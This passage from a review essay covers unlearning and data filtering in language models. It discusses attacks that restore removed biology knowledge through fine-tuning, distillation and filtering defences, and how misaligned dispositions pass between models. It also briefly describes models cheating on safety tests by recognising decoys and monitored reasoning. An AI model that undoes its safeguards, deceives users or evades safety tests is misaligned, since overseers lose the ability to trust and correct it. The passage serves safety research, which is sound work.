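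Comparisons can also mislead when models start with different amounts of the knowledge, since a model that starts with more has less to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compared methods at nearly equal accuracy on the forgotten facts, and then used Deeb and Roger's attack. Its own addition, which targets minor components of the model's internal representations, still left less knowledge to recover. *BLADE* (2026) has one of the best forgetting scores on a set of questions about fictitious authors, with a combined score for forgetting and usefulness of 0.97 against 0.83 for the next best method. Its forgetting also weakened when the researchers trained the model on the forgotten material again. They trained it on the same facts they then tested it on, so the result can't show whether the model recovered the knowledge or learned it anew.

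The remedy is to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge, and measure the unlearned model's relearning advantage over it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a test suite for models that handle images as well as text, does this by comparing each unlearned model with one trained only on the retained data, giving both the same retraining budget. It does not count high accuracy after unlimited retraining as evidence. Testers may also be able to detect remaining knowledge without attacking the model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimated the knowledge left in a language model's internal representations and found that models with more of it were easier to attack.

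Several results cited in this debate come from image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories and produce no text. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) made classifiers recognise a forgotten category again without using any pictures. They generated random points in the network's internal space, picked those the classifier categorised with the least confidence, labelled them as the forgotten category and retrained only the last layer. A classifier that was never trained on a category may also learn it easily this way, because the general features it has learned, such as shapes and textures, carry over. The researchers therefore subtracted the score of a classifier retrained without the category. Several unlearning methods left much to recover, but only some of them left more than the retrained classifier did.

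Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, also worked with image classifiers. They altered forgotten pictures too slightly for a person to notice, and looked for cases where the unlearned classifier recognised the altered picture but a retrained one didn't. This happened with over 7% of the forgotten pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. *SoK* uses the same collection to illustrate what it calls shallow unlearning, in which the forgetting holds for the current weights but not for nearby ones. These experiments show that image classifiers have the problem too, but their percentages can't be applied to language models.

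### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

If the old weights hold the hidden knowledge, a developer could copy the model's behaviour into new weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. (This is not the Lee behind the committee theorem.) Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce another's predictions. It is already a common way to make smaller, cheaper models.

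They first tested what a model's outputs can reveal. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. The oracle is what perfect unlearning of Korean would produce. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's predictions on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle in the same way.

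Next they trained all three networks on Korean for up to 500 steps. The random network learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The formerly bilingual network learned it much faster, though before this training its predictions had nearly matched those of the other two. The same happened with a model that had learned multiplication and division and then imitated one that hadn't.

This is the cleanest evidence for the persistence claim because it compares three models with the same architecture and near-identical outputs, only one of which had ever learned Korean. Most studies lack such a comparison. It also shows that models can differ in ways that tests of ordinary outputs may not detect. The difference probably arises because training changes weights only as far as the outputs require, so the old network could stop producing Korean while keeping what it had learned about the language.

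In practice a developer has no oracle to imitate, only a model suppressed by ordinary unlearning. Lee and colleagues found that training a fresh network to imitate such a model also works. They tested this with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. The student always relearned more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. However, the result depends on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills it should have kept, compared with 80% for the uncertainty method, and the RMU student was less robust.

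Training a fresh network costs nearly as much as training the original. To save some of it, the researchers damaged the suppressed model instead of starting over, and then repaired it by distillation:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) · θ(suppressed) + αβ*N*

*N* is random noise, β scales it, and α sets how much of the old network to destroy. At α = 0 the network is unchanged, and when α and β are both 1 it is random. More damage made the network more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. For Korean, even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, while the arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

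The results were weaker on a realistic model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. The researchers tested the method with the WMDP questions and α at 0.25. It consistently slowed relearning but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by about 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers had repaired the network with only 0.015% as much text as its original training used, and they think an AI company with more data and computing power would do better. Nobody has published that test on a model of the size people use.

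### Leaving the knowledge out

The most direct way to ensure that a model lacks some knowledge is never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used unfiltered data for one model and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for others.

The filter works in two stages. A program first checks each document for at least two terms from a list compiled from 24,453 biology papers. More than 90% of documents fall below that threshold and are kept. A small trained classifier then selects which of the rest to drop. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skips the classifier and drops every document the word list catches, about 8% of the total. No version measurably reduced the models' ability in unrelated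 subjects.

The researchers also had to fix the WMDP biology test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, so a model can look knowledgeable without knowing any biology. They discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second version they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them. The filtered models scored at chance level on that second version.

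They then fine-tuned the models on the biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

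Besides being a defence, a filtered model provides the missing baseline for the sixteen-step attacks, because it is a comparable model that never learned the behaviour. If a model without the knowledge resists thousands of steps of biology training, a model that regains it in sixteen steps must have had it already. O'Brien and colleagues report a gap of more than a factor of ten, which roughly corresponds to a relearning advantage of ten or more for the models with safeguards added later.

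Ten thousand steps is still a modest obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and papers are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, yet they cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and the dangerous material itself would be harder to assemble.

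A larger gap in the defence is that the filtered models could still use information in the prompt. They did well on the biology questions when given the summary of a paper containing the answer. An assistant that can search the web could therefore find what its developers left out, at least where the material is public. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an adversary who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The models were also small and lacked assistant training, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from helping someone in a laboratory.

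*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that companies that keep their weights private could also use filtering to offer one model to the public and a full, unfiltered one to vetted customers. Most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a company could add the missing material later without starting again, but adding it would still be expensive for an outsider.

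### Passing safety from one model to another

Filtering has to happen before or during pretraining, so it can't help someone who already has a trained model. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (October 2026), Shang, Zhang and colleagues asked whether its benefits could be passed to a model that had already been trained. Their teacher was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had rewritten moderately unsafe web pages as safe ones and turned the worst pages into refusals and educational articles. Their first student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size.

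The student writes answers to prompts from SafeLM's training data, and at each word the researchers adjust the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's. Since the student produces the text, the teacher's guidance covers mistakes that the student would make. For comparison, they trained a student on answers the teacher had written. All the models got the same ordinary safety training, then a round of training on school mathematics of the kind a customer might do. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully, and their average accuracy on four tests of general ability.

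| Model, 1.7 billion parameters | Harmful, before mathematics | Harmful, after mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27% |
| SmolLM2, ordinary safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48% |
| SmolLM2, guided on its own answers | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48% |
| SmolLM2, trained on the teacher's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% | 47% |

The students in the last two rows looked equally safe before the mathematics training, but afterwards one was three times as harmful as the other. The guided student kept much of the teacher's durability without its poor general ability. The method also helped larger models from another family, though less. After the same mathematics training, a guided Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 11.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for one given ordinary safety training.

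The advantage disappeared once a deliberate attacker used enough harmful fine-tuning data. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the guided student gave harmful answers to 51% of a separate set of requests, and the ordinary student to 57%. Once the harmful share reached a fifth, there was no difference between them. SafeLM, the teacher, gave harmful answers to 23% at that share, so the student had inherited only part of its durability.

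Shang and colleagues also tried to transfer one model's lack of biology knowledge to another. They used a model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered data to guide Zephyr 7B, an open model that had the knowledge, and compared the result with RMU. The figures are accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

| Model | Before mathematics training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | 24.6% | 25.2% |
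| Zephyr 7B, guided by the teacher | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, unlearned with RMU | 28.1% | 36.3% |

RMU looks better in the first column, but worse after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics. (Unrelated training did not restore the knowledge in the *Beyond Forgetting* experiments, so how easily RMU can be reversed seems to depend on the details.) However, the guided Zephyr was trained starting from its old weights, and Lee and colleagues found that an old network trained to match an ignorant one relearns quickly when trained on the forgotten subject. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned the guided Zephyr only on mathematics, so their result shows that the forgetting survives ordinary use. Until someone repeats the test with biology papers, we can't conclude that the knowledge is gone.

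### Facts and dispositions

All the successful removals so far have been of knowledge or skills, such as virology, Korean and long division. But much of what developers want to suppress, such as deceiving a user, flattering a grader or agreeing to help with a crime, requires no rare facts. A model that understands what people believe and want already has what it needs to lie, and no filter can remove that understanding without ruining the model.

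O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that filtering out toxic and generally harmful text has sometimes produced assistants that were less robust to attacks through the prompt. In their own tests, models filtered this way weren't consistently harder to attack by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies, which can emerge from almost any of it. This would also explain why Li and colleagues could control toxicity better in a model trained on some toxic text.

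A disposition can even pass between models without any visible example of it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained student models under the word-by-word guidance of a misaligned teacher. In one version, it discarded every misaligned answer a student wrote before the student could learn from it. After three rounds of training, the Llama student gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time with this filter and 39.3% without it, and results for two other models were similar. The teacher's guidance on innocent-looking answers was enough to transfer the misalignment. Distillation may therefore fail to remove a disposition the way it removed Korean, because a teacher that still tends towards bad behaviour may pass on that tendency.

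Under the strict definition, removing a disposition leaves a model like one that never learned it, and such a model may be very easy to corrupt. The released GPT-OSS-20B picked up misalignment from insecure code faster than the suppressed version relapsed. Perfect removal would only return a model to the released version's state, which would protect it very little from an adversary who can fine-tune it. Deeb and Roger's test does not help either, because the parts of a disposition are not independent facts.

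The objection is weaker for behaviour that depends on particular information. To cheat on a safety test, a model has to recognise it, and it does so better if it has read about how developers build decoys and monitor a model's reasoning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* proposes removing such material, along with stories about misaligned AI, and says its results for knowledge should carry over, but does not test this. The closest evidence suggests that removing the stories may not help much. Tice and colleagues found that filtering out discussion of AI brought only marginal gains once they had added enough examples of well-behaved AI, and they judged those gains too small to justify the effort.

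Filtering can do more when the bad influence comes from a small set of later training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used a model to predict which of 1,000 ordinary chat examples, all of which had passed OpenAI's moderation filter, would make another model misaligned. Removing those examples led to the smallest increase in misalignment in all four models tested, with one tie. Removing half the data at random was the worst option for three of the four, so the benefit came from choosing the right examples to remove rather than training on fewer.

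SafeLM suggests that other methods can make a disposition durable. Its developers replaced unsafe text with refusals and explanations instead of only removing it, so the model was trained on examples of good conduct throughout pretraining. When 40% of its fine-tuning data was harmful, it gave harmful answers to 41% of requests, a lower rate than the guided student's when only 10% of the data was harmful. The tradeoff was a score of 5% on school mathematics, compared with 32% for an ordinary model of the same size.
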